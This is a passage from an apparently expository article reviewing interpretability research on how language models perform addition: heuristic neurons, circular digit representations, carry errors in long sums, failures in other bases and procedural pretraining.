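Nobody has run the equivalent test for slopes. It would mean training one model without the documents that explain how to calculate a slope and another without the documents that state the answers to the subtractions, then comparing how well each solves new problems.

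## Internal mechanisms and error patterns in addition

Most of the altered-data designs include tests of addition, so researchers can compare the results with measurements taken inside a model while it adds and with the pattern of its wrong answers. Both kinds of evidence suggest that models calculate many sums, though apparently not by the method taught in school.

### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of four pretrained models that do arithmetic. They used short problems that the model solved correctly, such as 226 − 68, in which each number fits in one token. To test a part of the network, they replaced its activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer's probability changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in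 the text. The later feed-forward layers then produce the answer, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, are enough to get it right.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond when one of the numbers is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. The researchers matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one such rule, and they call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

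This invented example shows how three partial rules could solve 27 + 62. Each rule adds a point to every answer that fits it.

| Rule | Answers it favors | 79 | 87 | 88 | 89 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number is in the twenties, the other in the sixties | 80 to 98 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The last digits are 7 and 2 | Ending in 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One number is odd, the other even | Odd | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
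| Total | | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Together the rules produce the correct answer, although none of them contains the sum or adds columns from right to left. Rules of this kind would be less reliable for 27 + 65, because both 82 and 92 are in the right range and end in 2. The model would need another rule to choose between them, and if that rule were too weak, the answer could be wrong by exactly ten.

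Such a collection of rules is a narrow procedure. It works on new pairs of numbers that the rules cover, but the rules assume base 10. The model may have memorized the rules themselves, as people memorize single-digit sums to add by the school method.

When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. One would expect this if the model combines the rules, but the result doesn't rule out recall of particular sums, since the small model that Du and colleagues trained stored its planted errors by adjusting similar neurons.

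The researchers also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved earlier in training, starting with the first that was good at arithmetic. The model developed its final set of rules gradually, and disabling the rules relevant to a problem greatly reduced accuracy in every copy. They found no sign that the model had first relied on another method, such as memorized sums, and later replaced it.

### The same neurons in word problems

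Chen and colleagues inferred from their work with false arithmetic that models solve expressions and word problems partly by the same process. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for such a process inside three Llama 3 models. They identified the neurons that mattered most for arithmetic in symbols, in word problems and in Python code, then kept those common to all three formats. Disabling these shared neurons severely impaired arithmetic in every format, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

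Sometimes a model solved a sum as a word problem or in code but failed when the same sum was written in symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of these addition failures. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit in different states. But the successful attempt involved the same two numbers, so the copied activity may have contained the finished answer. The disabling test is better evidence for a shared process.

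### Digits arranged in circles

Other studies examine how models represent the numbers they add. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) trained probes, which are simple functions that read a quantity from a model's internal state. Each probe read one digit as a point on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. For numbers not seen in training, the probes recovered every digit 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. Probes for the same numbers' base 9 digits succeeded only 7 and 8 percent of the time. Probes for reading the whole number as a single value almost always failed.

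To check whether Llama uses these digits, Levy and Geva moved one of them to the opposite side of its circle, which should change it by five. If they moved the tens digit in "375 + 0 =", for example, the model should answer 325. It gave the intended answer 10 to 15 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent by chance, and roughly half of its answers were close. The digits therefore affect the answer, but the model may also represent the number in other ways.

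Llama's errors are consistent with it representing numbers digit by digit. When it added seven numbers at once, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If it had treated each number as a single approximate quantity, it should have missed by 1 or 2 more often. Levy and Geva also note that Llama solved about half of its problems with seven two-digit numbers, even though there are around 10<sup>14</sup> such problems, far too many for all of them to have appeared in its training text.

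*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that a model represents each number as an angle on several circles of different sizes and adds numbers by adding their angles. On a circle with ten positions, 27 is at 7 and 62 is at 2, so their sum is at 9, which gives the last digit. Even if a circle with 100 positions only places the sum near 89, the two circles together identify it as 89.

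The circles and the partial rules may be two descriptions of much the same thing. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 9 follows a partial rule and also marks a position on the ten-position circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, in separate groups that each compute the sum for circles of a particular size. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in the instruction-tuned version of this model for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum. Nikankin and colleagues, however, consider the circles only part of a larger collection of rules.

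### Failing in base 9 without recalling an answer

If models add this way, they could fail in base 9 without having stored any answers. On a circle with ten positions, 7 + 2 is 9. Base 9 needs a circle with nine positions, where 7 + 2 returns to 0 and carries 1. A model with only the ten-position circle would answer 89 to 27 + 62 in base 9, even if it had never seen that sum.

This is an inference, because Levy and Geva didn't test addition in other bases. Their 7 percent for base 9 measures how well a probe can convert an ordinary number, such as 25, into its base-9 digits, 2 and 7, not how well the model adds in base 9. A question in base 9 already contains base-9 digits, so the model can read them as usual and needs only a new rule for combining them.

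The base-8 experiment by Ye and colleagues is the closest test. Gemma-2 9B often left the base-10 sum unchanged when both digits needed correcting, and it did no better when only the last digit was wrong. For example, 25 + 16 is 43 in base 8 but 41 in base 10. The model made the right correction in 14 of 100 such problems and made no correction in 83. In another 100 problems, the base-10 answer was also correct in base 8, but the model changed it in 7. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model can learn a simple adjustment from examples but struggles to learn when to apply it.

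Feucht and colleagues found a similar two-step process in questions about the calendar. Asked which month is six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. They showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from the month question into an ordinary addition problem, which often made the model answer 14. They did the same with questions the model had answered incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October. In 63 percent of these cases, the copied state produced the correct sum, such as 30 in this example, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

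That would count as a failure in an accuracy score, just as recalling a wrong month would. Similarly, a model could score low in base 9 because it adds correctly in base 10 but then skips the conversion or gets it wrong.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Llama's mechanism as a truly general and reliable algorithm. It is general in one sense, since the model uses it for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. But it always adds in base 10, so on its own it is a narrow procedure in the sense used here. The model also couldn't do explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24, even though weekdays, months and hours wrap around at those numbers.

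### What the errors in long sums look like

Studies of model internals mostly use short sums, but wrong answers to long ones are also informative. Bie and colleagues, who tested pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits, looked for two kinds of error:

- **Misalignment**: the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. Adding 27 to 620 instead of 62 would be an example.
- **Close carry error**: the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. The first mistake would turn 27 + 62 into 99, and the second would turn 27 + 63 into 80.

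Here is the share of each model's errors that fit one of these patterns.

| Model | Errors explained |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Most of Claude's errors were close carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 more often misaligned the numbers. Chance can't explain how common these errors were. If the first wrong digit in an answer were random, it would look like a close carry error only about 2 percent of the time. Bie and colleagues calculate that a random answer would look misaligned about 0.002 percent of the time.

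Recall is also a poor explanation, because a model is unlikely to have seen anything similar to most pairs of 50-digit numbers. The errors look like those of a procedure carried out badly, though they don't show which procedure. A model could make a carry error that leaves its answer close to the correct one while adding column by column or while combining partial rules.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for the carry errors. A model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate carries from columns it hasn't written yet. They propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

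Φ = *r*<sub>1</sub>/10 + *r*<sub>2</sub>/100 + *r*<sub>3</sub>/1000 + …

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*<sub>2</sub> is the sum in the one after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the tens digit of 27 + 62, Φ is 0.9, so the carry is 0, but a small overestimate of Φ would make the model carry 1. If the error in the estimate were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the model would carry wrongly 16 percent of the time. If Φ were 0.5, the model would almost never make a mistake.

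Wen and colleagues developed this account from Qwen3-4B's attempts to add three ten-digit numbers. The model's internal states varied smoothly with Φ, and errors clustered where Φ was close to a threshold. Probes could often read the correct digit from the model's state even when the model wrote a wrong one, so a wrong answer doesn't mean the correct information was missing.

Carry errors also explain much of the decline in accuracy on longer sums. About a fifth of columns in random sums add up to 9 or 10, so longer sums give a model more chances to make a carry error. Bie and colleagues selected problems with exactly 15 such columns and found that the position of the first carry error was often close to what we would expect if each column had the same independent chance of error. The match wasn't perfect, partly because several models made fewer errors at the last of these columns.

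Misalignment often depends on how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. It receives digits in groups of three from the left, so a seven-digit number becomes two full groups and a single digit. If it added digit by digit, as taught in school, there would be no reason to expect better accuracy on nine-digit numbers than on eight-digit ones.

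These models were current in 2025. No one appears to have published a rerun with the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models still fail at long addition without tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying its result. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) provides some evidence of digit errors in a different task, counting. It reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 wrong counts on long lists. But that model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so the errors may have occurred there.

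### Pretraining on simple algorithms

Researchers can also ask what a model needs before it learns to add. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pretrained small transformers on sequences generated by simple algorithms, then fine-tuned them on addition and other tasks. One algorithm removed repeated symbols from a list, so that 1 2 2 became 1 2. Another was a cellular automaton, which repeatedly updates each cell in a row of zeros and ones based on its neighbors.

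None of this pretraining data contained sums, so stored answers couldn't explain any benefit for addition. To find which parts of the network carried the benefit, the researchers transferred only some of the pretrained weights and initialized the rest randomly. In reversed addition, the model writes the last digit of the answer first. The scores below are percentages after fine-tuning.

| Weights transferred | Addition | Reversed addition |
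|---|---|---|
| All, from removing repeats | 53.4 | 44.6 |
| Attention only, from removing repeats | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| All, from the automaton | 69.6 | 91.0 |
| Feed-forward only, from the automaton | 63.1 | 70.5 |
| Attention from removing repeats, feed-forward from the automaton | 80.3 | 82.9 |

Many of these scores varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, transferring everything was sometimes worse than transferring the attention layers alone, which suggests that the other layers had learned something specific to removing repeats.

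Pretraining can also help by giving the weights a more suitable size. To check for this effect, Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the transferred weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Shuffling removed much of the benefit for addition, so the arrangement mattered. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), a longer study of this kind of training, reports that its benefits persist after further fine-tuning.

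The fine-tuning data did contain sums, so these scores can't show whether the finished models recalled answers or calculated them. But the experiment shows that a model can learn something useful for addition from data without any arithmetic. So in experiments that withhold examples of a skill, apparently unrelated text may still help a model learn it.

### What internal evidence can miss

Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rules themselves and counted a neuron as following one if at least 60 percent of its activity pattern matched. A different list of rules might have produced a different description of the same neurons. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which gives a similar account of how models compare measurements, acknowledges that its findings don't uniquely identify the mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues studied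 only models that can read several digits as one token, and they note that models that read digits one at a time may work differently.

A probe can read information that the model may not use in its calculation. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read carries from the internal states of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct but couldn't reliably change them. Dalton chose pairs of problems in which switching a carry should change just one digit of the answer. In the final model, one method of switching the carry produced the predicted answer for 12.5 percent of 64 pairs, and another never did. The carry may be spread across more of the network than these methods changed, or the model may not use the kind of carry taught in school.

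Small models are easier to study but may add differently from large ones. In *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), Maltoni and Ferrara trained a small model on binary addition and multiplication and concluded that it converts the digits to a value, calculates with that value and converts the result back to digits. The error patterns Levy and Geva reported are evidence that Llama 3 8B does not use this method. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports an explicit representation of the carry in a small multiplication model and suggests that large models lack one because their training data never required systematic carrying.

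Most of the internal studies also examine answers that a model gives immediately, whereas many models now write out their steps first. Dalton tested whether those steps matter by preventing Olmo from attending to parts of its written working. Hiding the sentence that used a carry disrupted the answers little more than hiding a random sentence did. But hiding the preceding sentence as well, where the model had usually calculated the carry, disrupted the final model's answers more than hiding a random pair did. It also disrupted other digits, so the effect can't be attributed to the carry alone. Still, the model seems to do part of the calculation through its written text, which a study of immediate answers would miss.
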